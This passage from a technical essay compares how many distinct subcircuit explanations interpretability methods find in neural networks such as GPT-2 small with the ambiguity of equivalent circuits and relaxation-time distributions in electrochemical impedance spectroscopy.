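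*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every subcircuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so a coarser interpretation is never the only one. The two need not conflict, because they differ in level of detail. Méloux and colleagues excluded this case by fixing the level of detail at logic gates.

### What the explanations disagree about

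The counts include both serious and trivial disagreements. Méloux and colleagues give more detail on a second XOR network of the same size, which had 59 perfect subcircuits with 114,230 readings in total. They list all 24 readings for one of these subcircuits.

Half of the variety comes from the choice of threshold. One neuron in the first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. Reading this graded activity as 0 or 1 requires a threshold. A threshold between the upper two levels gives "neither input is 1", and one between the lower two gives "not both inputs are 1". Twelve readings use each threshold.

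Other readings differ only in situations that never arise. In two of them, the second-layer neurons, here called U and V, take the following values.

| Inputs | U | V | Output | "not U" | "V and not U" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No input produces this | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |

In one reading, the output neuron computes "not U", and in the other it computes "V and not U". These differ only when U and V are both 0, which no input to the network produces. The consistency test checks only states that occur, so both readings pass. Similarly, the one-picofarad capacitor in the earlier example could not be detected because it made a difference only at frequencies that the instrument could not apply.

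In the opposite direction, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four aligned perfectly with the second network. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent and use the same neurons, but a neuron that holds "both" in one holds "not both" in the other. The other two are equivalent to each other in the same way and only add a superfluous step. Choosing between equivalent formulas is close to swapping the two pairs in circuit A, which only swaps their names. The ambiguity about location is less trivial, because either of two neurons in the first layer can hold "at least one".

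The enumeration would also count a perfect subcircuit again each time one adds a harmless edge to it, much as splitting a resistor in two adds to the list of equivalent circuits. The raw numbers therefore overstate how much the explanations contradict each other, but the main result still holds, since the criteria don't single out one explanation.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for "where-then-what" and from 8 to 3,700 for "what-then-where". No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, so training isn't needed to produce them. A follow-up on similar networks, *Characterizing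 Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, confirms that wider layers have more equivalent subcircuits, but reports only a weak correlation between sparsity and uniqueness.

Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which has 784 inputs and distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They made its final part narrow enough to search exhaustively and found 3,209 perfect subcircuits there. Any perfect subcircuit of the front part can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect subcircuits or at least 3,209.

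### Three sources of multiplicity

With language models, researchers have to search for subcircuits by approximate methods, using a sample of prompts. Two searches may return different subcircuits because the network is redundant, the criterion of fit is loose or the estimates are unstable.

Redundancy means the network contains several mechanisms that can each do the task. Suppose two pathways compute the same answer and either is enough to determine the output. Each passes the faithfulness test perfectly, however many prompts are used. Of the three sources, this one most resembles the exact equivalence of circuits A, B and C, which no one can tell apart even with perfect impedance data. But at most one of those circuits matches the structure of a given cell, whereas both pathways exist in the network. A researcher who finds one pathway has therefore found a real mechanism, and is wrong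 only if they claim it is the only one.

Estimation is unstable when the search result depends on the sample of prompts, approximations or arbitrary settings, although a better search would find a single answer. A similar problem arises with a poorly constrained parameter, such as the resistance in the simulation by Alavi and colleagues. The resistance had a unique true value in theory, but the estimates scattered by a fifth of that value.

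A loose criterion accepts subcircuits that differ in ways that matter for the explanation. Its counterpart in electrochemistry depends on why it is loose. If the criterion tolerates errors, a tighter tolerance narrows the choice of subcircuits, just as it would narrow the range of ionic resistances for the coin cell, where George and Brenneis accepted anything from 80 to 110 Ω. If the criterion leaves out the relevant behaviour, as the consistency test does when U and V are both 0, the case is closer to exact equivalence, because greater precision doesn't help and the researcher needs a different measurement.

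Méloux and colleagues tried every subcircuit in their Boolean networks and found more than one that reproduced the same behaviour, so multiplicity can arise without unstable estimation. In language models, all three sources of multiplicity can be present at once.

### Subcircuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for subcircuits that are as different as possible. Most of their experiments use GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, and a standard task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The model's graph has about 32,500 edges.

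Their method gives each edge e an adjustable number lₑ and converts it to a value σ(lₑ) between 0 and 1, which acts roughly as the probability of keeping the edge. The search minimizes

L = L_fidelity + λₛL_sparsity + λ_cL_complete + λₒL_overlap.

The fidelity term penalizes poor performance by the subcircuit when all other edges carry zero. The sparsity term penalizes keeping many edges, and the completeness term is there so that the rest of the network can't do the task without the subcircuit. Chen and colleagues added the last term,

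L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges of a subcircuit found earlier,

where |E| is the number of edges in the graph. It pushes each new search away from the edges of the old result.

Two searches returned subcircuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. On eight other benchmarks, mostly of grammar, the overlap was 5.1% to 11.0%, and accuracy was at least 91%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model's ability to do a task doesn't reside in one privileged mechanism.

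The reported results suggest a more qualified conclusion. Removing the smaller subcircuit leaves more than nine tenths of the larger one in place. The complete larger subcircuit works perfectly on its own, but the network left after the removal gets only 46% right, slightly worse than guessing. Either the 96 edges shared by the two subcircuits are necessary, or the many edges outside the larger subcircuit interfere with it.

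Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches with the overlap penalty, and the resulting subcircuits averaged 929 edges. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 subcircuits, where one would expect none by chance, while the large remainder varied. A subcircuit of just these eleven edges got over 90% of the answers right. They therefore look very much like a common core, although Chen and colleagues write that more searches do "not lead to convergence onto a common core".

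They also looked for the smallest part of this core that still works and found a chain of three edges. It runs from the input to the first layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each word separately), then to one attention head in a late layer, and then to the output. On its own, the chain gave the right name 86.7% of the time. In the otherwise intact model, removing any one of the three edges left the accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling because removing one edge already stops whatever travels along the whole chain, so removing a second must do further damage in some other way.

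The three edges were much harder to replace as a set. Removing all of them from the subcircuits found earlier lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%, about the level of guessing. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three in new searches, they found no subcircuit above 80% accuracy. They found accurate subcircuits without the chain only after splitting the prompts by which name comes first, and each order needed a separate subcircuit. The evidence therefore shows that no single edge is indispensable, but the three may be indispensable as a group for the task as a whole.

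Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that subcircuits with low overlap should be expected. If each edge adds a roughly fixed contribution to the model's scores, then a large graph has so many possible subsets of edges that two of them must add up to nearly the same total. The proof requires more subsets of a given size s than there are distinguishable totals, of which there may be as many as

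K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D,

where B bounds the contribution of an edge, δ is the tolerance, and D is the number of scores, counted over all prompts. The proof treats each attention head and each MLP as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ subsets of any given size. K is at least 2^D, so with two scores per prompt the condition fails from 78 prompts onwards. The proof also assumes that the subcircuits stay close to the full model. It shows how redundancy could arise, but the case that it does arise in GPT-2 rests on the experiments.

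*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides some support from other models, reporting structurally different subcircuits with identical functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Different mechanisms for different phrasings

A network may also use several mechanisms without being redundant, if each handles its own share of the inputs. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate subcircuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. The prompts followed several templates, which fell into two groups. Subcircuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues saw the same dependence on templates in two other tasks and in a second model.

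They also examined the sparse models that Gao and colleagues had trained to be easy to interpret. The task was to close a string with the correct quotation mark, and different templates still led to different subcircuits. The overlap between templates increased as the models became sparser, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the increase doesn't show that the mechanisms had merged into one.

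Averaging over mixed prompts can hide differences between mechanisms. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a single faithful subcircuit can combine distinct mechanisms, and subcircuits found on one variant of a task may perform poorly on another. Because these mechanisms give different results on different prompts, a researcher can tell them apart by testing each on the other's prompts. Circuits A, B and C can't be distinguished this way because they are exactly equivalent.

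### What a criterion of fit lets through

Chen and colleagues directly tested how much the criterion matters by running another search method, Edge Pruning, with two measures of fit. The first depends only on whether the subcircuit predicts the right answer. The second compares the subcircuit's probabilities for every possible next word with those of the full model.

| Task | Measure of fit | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run |
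|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Right answer | 6.4% | 35 |
| Indirect object | All probabilities | 34.0% | 226 |
| Python documentation | Right answer | 10.9% | 329 |
| Python documentation | All probabilities | 34.4% | 1,570 |

The stricter measure made the subcircuits much more alike, though still far from identical. Chen and colleagues suspect that this measure retains edges that preserve the model's output in general but have little to do with the task. They may be right, but that would also mean that some of the variety among subcircuits under the weaker measure comes from what that measure leaves out.

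The three-edge chain shows how little a subcircuit needs to get the right answers. An attention head normally uses two of its inputs, the queries and keys, to set how much weight each word gets, and a third, the values, to set what is copied from each word. The chain feeds only the values and leaves everything else at zero, so the head must weight all the words so far equally, and its output is a plain average with one contribution from each word. Such a subcircuit cannot compute who gave something to whom. It could still choose the right name if every occurrence of a name lowered that name's score, because the wrong name occurs twice and the right one only once. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation, but the wiring allows few others. A score of 86.7% is therefore weak evidence that the full model solves the task in the same way.

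*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines a similar weakness in experiments on groups of neurons. It starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which the language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", then answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had almost no effect. This shows that the chosen group matters, but removing a different group might also have changed the answer to "Simba".

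Yavuz did not have enough memory to run that model, so he reproduced the effect in three smaller ones, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question had two steps, as in "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model's margin m₀ is its score for "Scar" minus its score for "Simba", and the answer flips if the intervention lowers the margin by more than m₀. A group of 12 neurons has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

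The full group flipped the answer in 28 of 32 cases, and random neurons never did. Flipping it took between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence was low, appearing in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and so treats this comparison as exploratory. Yavuz also tested the disjoint subsets only on scores, not on the text the model would have written.

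Much of the pattern arises because the neurons' effects came close to adding up. If they added exactly, two disjoint subsets could each flip the answer only when the whole group's effect was more than twice the margin, which is more likely when the margin is small. The joint effects were somewhat smaller than the sums, so the actual limit is a little lower. The median effect was between 1.5 and 1.9 times the margin, so many cases fell near this limit. On this view, the disjoint subsets are parts of one sum, each large enough to flip the answer, and their existence doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms.

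Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention can mislead even with a random control. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a small model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their activations on other capital questions changed almost nothing. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city.

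### Unstable estimates

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the subcircuit found by the search depends on the sample of prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three language tasks. For each combination of model and task, they resampled the original prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the search each time. On average, a pair of the resulting subcircuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either.

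Searches can find different subcircuits partly because the scores they use to select edges vary between prompts. A search first scores each edge by how much the output changes when one overwrites the value it carries. Even when Méloux and colleagues computed these effects exactly, the standard deviation between prompts was often about half the mean. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. The search then averages each edge's scores across prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges, so a small change in the average can replace one edge with another. Changing the method had an even larger effect, and in the most extreme cases the resulting subcircuit overlapped by less than 10% with a typical one for the same task.

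Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which would persist with unlimited data. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. In the resampling experiment, the subcircuits also disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so they were hardly a set of equally good explanations.

Better estimation does help. Wu and colleagues replaced the scoring rule of the leading method, EAP-IG. Both rules change the input gradually, in K steps, from a version that suggests the wrong answer to one that suggests the right one. If aₖ is an activation after k steps and gₖ is the sensitivity of the output to it at that point, the scores are

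EAP-IG: ((a_K − a₀)/K) Σ gₖ, and the new rule: Σ gₖ(aₖ₊₁ − aₖ).

The older rule gives every step the same weight. The new one weights each sensitivity by how much the activation changes at that step, so a high sensitivity counts for little if the activation hardly changes there. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, the new rule produced subcircuits that overlapped at least as much as those from the older rule, and often more.

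In image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 97.3% between runs with different random seeds. This is reassuring about the estimation but doesn't establish that the subcircuit is unique. A stable procedure may return the same one of many equally good subcircuits every time, just as a fit of the B layout always returns the same values even if the cell has a different structure. Subcircuits can also appear stable because they are described too coarsely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that subcircuits made of whole components were consistent across examples, but largely because the same MLP blocks appeared for every task. Subcircuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent across examples.

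Some of the variation comes from how fit is measured. Faithfulness is often a ratio whose denominator is the full model's response to a change of input. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores on individual prompts mostly occur when this response is close to zero, because dividing by it turns a small discrepancy into a very large error. For one prompt, the error was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 in a larger subcircuit. They consider this kind of variation largely harmless.

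### Seven defensible choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what all this would mean for two competent analysts who study the same model. The study again used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. It varied seven choices, with every option taken from published software:

- the method for scoring edges
- the value that replaces an ablated activation
- the way of corrupting the prompts
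- the measure of success
- the threshold for accepting a subcircuit
- the type of prompt
- the random selection of prompts.

Of 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a subcircuit. A fixed rule then turned each subcircuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether it involves few or many components. A company might file this kind of statement under the European Union's AI Act.

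The statements differed in 73.2% of all pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) attributed it to a few components in late layers. The measure of success was the most influential of the seven choices, but even pairs that shared it differed in 59.4% of cases. The disagreement rate fell to about 27% when only subcircuits of equal size were compared, against 42% for random subcircuits.

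Mahale also checked whether the subcircuits were different versions of the same mechanism, in which case they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two subcircuits agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale concludes that the subcircuits are not interchangeable.

This is convincing evidence of how much freedom analysts have, for one model and one task. It is weaker evidence that equally good explanations exist, because many of these subcircuits performed poorly. They ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. About a third had only 10, and these chose the right name 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The median pair shared just 4% of its edges, largely because the subcircuits differed so much in size. In nearly half of all pairs, one subcircuit was at least 25 times as large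 as the other, so they could not share more than 4% of their edges, whichever edges they contained.

Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from unstable estimation and a threshold that accepts poor fits. But the larger subcircuits were not equivalent either, even with accuracies of up to 95%. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so even subcircuits with few errors failed on largely different prompts. Circuits A, B and C, by contrast, agree at every frequency, including unmeasured ones.

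## Relaxation-time distributions and the assumptions that select one

An analyst who doesn't want to choose a circuit can compute a distribution of relaxation times (DRT) instead. It shows how much of a system's resistance belongs to each time constant, and electrochemists usually read each peak as one process. Hahn, Schindler and colleagues (2019), in *Optimized Process Parameters for a Reproducible Distribution of Relaxation Times Analysis*, call the method "model-free" because the analyst doesn't have to choose a circuit or guess the number of processes. In their example, the arcs of two resistor–capacitor pairs merge into one lopsided arc on the Nyquist plot, but the DRT of the same spectrum has two clear peaks.

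*The utility and limitations of distribution of relaxation times (DRT) methods* (2025) argues that DRT results depend strongly on a parameter that the analyst selects. This parameter affects which of many well-fitting distributions the analyst sees. The paper also argues that DRT assumes a specific model, so its time constants need not be those of the physical system. The assumed model determines what a peak in the distribution represents.

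### One layout for every spectrum

The DRT treats the cell as a resistor R₀ in series with an endless chain of resistor–capacitor pairs:

Z(ω) = R₀ + ∫ γ(τ)/(1 + iωτ) d ln τ.

The fraction 1/(1 + iωτ) is the impedance of a parallel resistor–capacitor pair with a resistance of 1 Ω and time constant τ, and γ(τ) d ln τ is the total resistance of the pairs with time constants near τ. The area under a peak is therefore a resistance. A single resistor–capacitor pair gives an infinitely narrow spike, while a resistor–CPE pair gives a broad hump.

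Circuits A, B and C from the earlier example all have the same DRT, with a spike of 1 Ω at 1 second and another at 2 seconds, because the DRT depends only on the impedance and theirs is identical. The DRT gives one description for all three by using the layout of A. If the cell is really a single electrode with the structure of B, its charge-transfer resistance of 1.8 Ω does not appear in the distribution.

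Given this layout, perfect data would fix γ uniquely. *Distribution of Relaxation Times Analysis for Impedance Spectra Containing Resistive-Inductive Characteristics* (Plank, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that obtains γ(τ) by replacing iω in the impedance with −1/τ, approached from two sides. An instrument cannot apply such values, just as it cannot reach the poles that George and Brenneis used. The DRT is therefore identifiable, but with real data it is often not practically identifiable.

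### Two processes or one

To compute a DRT, the analyst fixes a grid of time constants τ₁, …, τₙ in advance and looks for the resistance γₖ at each one:

Z(ωₘ) ≈ R₀ + Σₖ γₖ/(1 + iωₘτₖ).

Subtracting R₀ gives the matrix equation Z = Aγ, where the entry of A in row m and column k is 1/(1 + iωₘτₖ). A small example shows why solving this linear system directly fails.

Suppose a cell has two processes of 0.5 Ω each, with time constants of 1.0 and 1.2 seconds. A rival explanation is a single process of 1 Ω at 1.1 seconds. Writing s for iω again, the difference between the two impedances is

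0.5/(1 + s) + 0.5/(1 + 1.2s) − 1/(1 + 1.1s) = 0.01s²/((1 + s)(1 + 1.1s)(1 + 1.2s)).

The factor 0.01 is the square of half the gap between the two time constants. The difference is largest near ω = 1.3 radians per second, where it reaches about 0.0032 Ω. The impedance has a magnitude of about 0.58 Ω there, so 1% noise is nearly twice as large as the difference.

Combining all the frequencies doesn't help much. With ten points per tenfold step in frequency and noise of 0.01 Ω in the real and imaginary parts, fitting the rival instead of the true model raises chi-squared by only about 0.7 on average. The noise alone contributes about 1 for every number in the spectrum. An analyst cannot tell from these data whether the cell has one process or two. Doubling the gap between the time constants would more than triple the difference.

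The example also shows why the matrix A is nearly singular. Adding 0.5 Ω at 1.0 seconds, removing 1 Ω at 1.1 seconds and adding 0.5 Ω at 1.2 seconds changes the impedance by at most 0.0032 Ω. A matrix is singular if some nonzero change in γ leaves Aγ unchanged, and many changes like this one leave it almost unchanged. A finer grid brings A closer to singular because neighbouring columns become more alike.

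Hahn and colleagues measured the problem by the condition number, the largest factor by which the matrix can magnify a relative error in the data. For 100 to 500 time constants, it was above 10¹⁹. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, too few to distinguish such a matrix from a singular one. They also recommend using three times as many time constants as frequencies, which gives more unknowns than equations because each frequency supplies only two real numbers.

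An unrestricted fit uses these nearly invisible changes to follow the noise, and returns large positive and negative resistances that almost cancel. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed when tiny changes in the data can change the solution this much. The review *Distribution of relaxation times* (Wang, Wang and Ciucci, 2025) describes a "credibility gap" between the method's intuitive appeal and the artifacts that subjective choices can produce.

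### Penalties as prior beliefs

Effendy, Song and Bazant (2020), in *Analysis, Design, and Generalization of Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy (EIS) Inversion Algorithms*, argue that every workable DRT algorithm must limit the complexity of the distribution and have some way of setting the limit. The commonest way is ridge regression, also known as Tikhonov regularization. It chooses the γ that minimizes

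‖Z − Aγ‖² + λ‖Lγ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. The left-hand term measures the misfit. The matrix L determines what the penalty applies to: the resistances themselves if L is the identity matrix, or their slope or curvature along the grid if L computes first or second differences. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To solve the problem, one stacks the real and imaginary parts of Z and A so that all numbers are real, and sets the derivative with respect to γ to zero. This gives

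(AᵀA + λLᵀL)γ = AᵀZ.

Fitting without the penalty requires inverting AᵀA, which is nearly singular. The penalty adds a term that makes the matrix safely invertible. Suppose L is the identity and A scales a pattern of resistances by a factor q. An unpenalized fit divides the corresponding part of the data, including its noise, by q. Ridge regression multiplies it by q/(q² + λ), which is almost the same as dividing by q when q² is much larger than λ, and is close to zero when q is tiny. The estimate therefore keeps the patterns that the data determine well and suppresses the others.

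The same formula follows from a statement of belief. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the probability of the data given γ is proportional to exp(−‖Z − Aγ‖²/2σ²). Suppose that before seeing the data the analyst assigns each γ a probability proportional to exp(−‖Lγ‖²/2ρ²), which favours small values of Lγ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of γ after seeing the data is proportional to the product of the two. The most probable γ then minimizes

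‖Z − Aγ‖² + (σ²/ρ²)‖Lγ‖²,

which is ridge regression with λ = σ²/ρ². So an analyst who picks a value of λ has, in effect, stated how large the resistances or their differences should be compared with the noise. Effat and Ciucci (2017), in *Bayesian and hierarchical Bayesian based regularization*, recommend making such priors explicit, so that electrochemists can build their experience into them.

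Other penalties express other beliefs. The following distributions have the same total resistance, and noise of 1% hides the differences between their impedances.

| Resistance at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 s | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Number of nonzero values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 0 Ω | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0 and 0.5 Ω | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33 Ω | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |

Ridge regression with the identity matrix selects the even spread, and a rule that penalizes the number of nonzero values selects the single process. The sum of absolute values, which is also the penalty in standard sparse autoencoders, equals the total resistance, so it is the same for both and doesn't increase when resistance is concentrated at one time constant. None of the three rules selects the middle row, which is the cell in the example.

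Better data would eventually show that the single process is wrong, but smooth humps are much harder to rule out. A bell-shaped spread of time constants with the same mean and standard deviation as the two processes gives an impedance that differs from theirs by only about 0.00004 Ω. A smoothness penalty also spreads the single time constant of an ideal resistor–capacitor pair into a hump. Hahn and colleagues suggest reading a wide peak as a sign of, for example, widely varying particle sizes, but the penalty adds to the width of every peak.

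Most programs also require every γₖ to be zero or positive, because a chain of ordinary resistors and capacitors contains no negative resistance. The Gaussian prior alone would make negative values as likely as positive ones. The constraint rules out the large positive and negative values that cancel each other in an unrestricted fit, but it is wrong for some cells. Plank and colleagues point out that wiring and windings make batteries partly inductive at high frequencies, and that some fuel cells behave inductively at low ones. Analysts often remove the inductive data, which adds an error of unknown size.

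Some methods, such as the Van Cittert algorithm, have no explicit penalty term. The algorithm refines an estimate step by step and stops before it fits the noise, so the number of steps controls the smoothing, as λ does in penalized methods. Boukamp (2019), in *A Critical View on the Application of Distribution of Relaxation Times*, notes that all the methods require the user to adjust a smoothing parameter.

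### How much smoothing

Hahn and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 10 using a computed spectrum of two processes, an ideal pair of 5 milliohms at 0.5 milliseconds and a resistor–CPE pair of 7 milliohms at 5 milliseconds. The total area hardly changed, but extra ripples that an analyst could mistake for processes appeared at the lowest values of λ, and the two real peaks began to merge at the highest.

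They then tried three published rules for choosing λ. The discrepancy method computes one DRT from the real parts of the data and another from the imaginary parts, and picks the λ at which the two agree best. Cross-validation uses the DRT from one part to predict the other. The L-curve method plots the size of the solution against the misfit and picks the λ at the corner, beyond which a closer fit requires a much larger solution. The rules gave 0.13, less than 0.00001 and 0.0006, respectively.

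The last two values left ripples, so only the first was usable. But when Hahn and colleagues replaced the CPE with an ordinary capacitor, the same rule gave 2, which smoothed too much. They settled on 0.1 because smaller values added ripples without reducing the error much. They could recognize the ripples as false because they had computed the spectrum themselves. With an unknown cell, an analyst who discards a small peak as a ripple relies on an expectation about the cell.

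Even with λ fixed at 0.1, two solving algorithms gave different curves. Only one showed a small extra peak at short time constants, although both gave a total resistance of 12.1 milliohms.

*Selecting the Regularization Parameter in the Distribution of Relaxation Times* (Maradesa, Py and colleagues, 2023) more systematically compared five forms of cross-validation, the L-curve and a hierarchical Bayesian method on synthetic spectra. Generalized cross-validation and a modified form of it gave the most accurate values of λ. The hierarchical method did better still when one of these two set its starting parameter, and it outperformed even ridge regression with the best possible λ. It can do this because its penalty varies in strength along the time axis, so the curve can be smooth in one place and sharp in another.

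Automatic selection makes results reproducible, and generalized cross-validation is a sensible default on this evidence. However, its accuracy on synthetic spectra depends on which spectra researchers generate. No rule for λ can recover what the noise has hidden, so for the processes at 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, automatic selection can only make the choice consistent.

Bayesian methods can report the uncertainty by returning a range of distributions with their probabilities. Wang and colleagues explain in their DRT review that the resulting uncertainty bands widen as the noise grows. *Adaptive Distribution of Relaxation Time Analysis Using Bayesian Mixtures* (2025) also infers the number of processes. These probabilities are still conditional on the prior and on the assumption that the cell behaves like a chain of resistor–capacitor pairs, so the bands don't reflect the possibility that it contains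 something else.

### Four methods on one known spectrum

To handle inductive cells without cutting off data, Plank and colleagues dropped the non-negativity constraint and let negative resistances represent inductive behaviour. They tested this on a circuit with a series resistor of 220 Ω, a broad inductive process of 500 Ω at 4 microseconds and a broad capacitive process of 1,000 Ω at 5 milliseconds. The spectrum had 81 frequencies and about 1% noise. They analysed it with ridge regression, the Van Cittert algorithm and sparse-spike deconvolution, which looks for isolated sharp peaks. For comparison they used ELSA, which searches for the smallest system that can reproduce the data.

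| | Series resistance | Inductive total | Capacitive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 220 Ω | −500 Ω | 1,000 Ω |
| Exact DRT | 234 Ω | −486 Ω | 986 Ω |
| Ridge regression | 215 Ω | −483 Ω | 1,013 Ω |
| Van Cittert | 226 Ω | −485 Ω | 977 Ω |
| Sparse spikes | 235 Ω | −482 Ω | 982 Ω |
| ELSA | 238 Ω | −483 Ω | 946 Ω |

Even the exact DRT doesn't recover the circuit's values. The tails of the positive and negative humps overlap and cancel, and 14 Ω of each process ends up in the series resistance.

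Ridge regression underestimated the series resistance, R₀, because it assigned 13.2 Ω to time constants shorter than the measurement could detect. Within the measured range, resistor-capacitor pairs with such short time constants behave like plain resistors, so the data cannot separate them from R₀, as with the two resistors in the sealed box. The ridge penalty determines the split because its sum of squares falls when some of the resistance is moved out of R₀ and spread over several time constants.

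The totals agree quite well, and every capacitive total is within about 4% of the exact value, but the shapes of the distributions differ more. ELSA needed a system of order 10, compared with 164 for the other methods, and it represented each broad hump as a row of separate peaks. An analyst who counted those peaks would report too many processes.

Plank and colleagues say they did not intend to rank the methods, and one spectrum would not be enough to do so. The spectrum was also an easy case for counting peaks, because its two time constants differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The test does show that dropping the non-negativity constraint can work, and that methods with quite different priors can give similar total resistances but different numbers of peaks.

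### A simulated liquid

On real cells, nobody can check a DRT against a complete list of the processes. Fairchild, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular interpretability of the bulk electrochemical impedance of concentrated electrolytes*, avoided this problem by simulating the motion of every ion in an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at room temperature without any solvent. They simulated 432 pairs of ions at four temperatures from 350 to 425 kelvin, and at 1,000 kelvin for comparison. The simulation had no electrodes, so the impedance comes from a uniform liquid. They calculated the conductivity σ(ω) from fluctuations in the current, and the impedance is proportional to 1/σ(ω).

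The Nyquist plots showed lopsided arcs that a single resistor–capacitor pair fitted poorly. The reason becomes clear from an expansion of the conductivity at low frequencies:

σ(ω) = σ₀ + iσ₁ω + σ₂ω² + …

A single pair corresponds to the first two terms. Keeping the σ₂ term as well gives a second-order formula,

Z(ω) ≈ R/(1 + i(σ₁/σ₀)ω + (σ₂/σ₀)ω²),

where R is the resistance to direct current. This follows the simulated arcs much more closely, although some differences remain. Fairchild and colleagues obtained the coefficients from the simulated current and conductivity, without fitting the impedance.

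They also traced σ₂ to the motion of the ions. An ion in this liquid rattles inside a cage of neighbours and moves on only when the cage rearranges. The drag on the current therefore depends on how the current flowed earlier. A memory function κ(t) gives the weight of the current a time t ago, and three decaying exponentials describe it very well:

κ(t) = Ae^(−at) + Be^(−bt) + Ce^(−ct).

The coefficients σ₀ and σ₁ depend only on averages over the three decays, while σ₂ also depends on how far apart the decay times are. When Fairchild and colleagues set that spread to zero, the arc became symmetric.

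In an appendix, Fairchild and colleagues computed the DRT of the same spectra with a standard program and found at least three peaks at every temperature. These would usually be read as at least three independent processes, each with its own resistance and capacitance. They reject this reading because a uniform liquid has no separate parts for the resistance-capacitance pairs to represent. They also report that the peaks don't match the timescales they had derived from the simulation. The second-order formula produced several similar peaks, so a single response with three coefficients can look like several processes. They conclude that reading the spectrum as a superposition of three pairs loses "all microscopic interpretability".

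Their own equations suggest that this goes too far. According to them, the conductivity is proportional to 1/(κ(ω) + iω), where κ(ω) is the memory function's counterpart at each frequency. The impedance is therefore proportional to

κ(ω) + iω = A/(a + iω) + B/(b + iω) + C/(c + iω) + iω.

The first fraction equals (A/a)/(1 + iω/a), which is the form of the impedance of a resistor–capacitor pair with time constant 1/a. If A, B and C are positive, the liquid has the same impedance as three such pairs in series with an inductor. An accurate DRT should then have three peaks, at the three decay times of the memory function. Fairchild and colleagues instead compared the peaks with an average of the decay times, a measure of their spread, and a much shorter time set by the total friction, so a mismatch doesn't make the peaks meaningless.

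The usual interpretation of the peaks would still be wrong. The three decays are components of the drag on one current in one uniform liquid, not three separate processes that each have a resistor and a capacitor. In the example with 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, a prior could lead the analyst to the wrong number of parts. Here the number may well be right, but the analyst has assumed the wrong kind of part. More precise data would not reveal the mistake, because a chain of resistor-capacitor pairs can fit this impedance perfectly.

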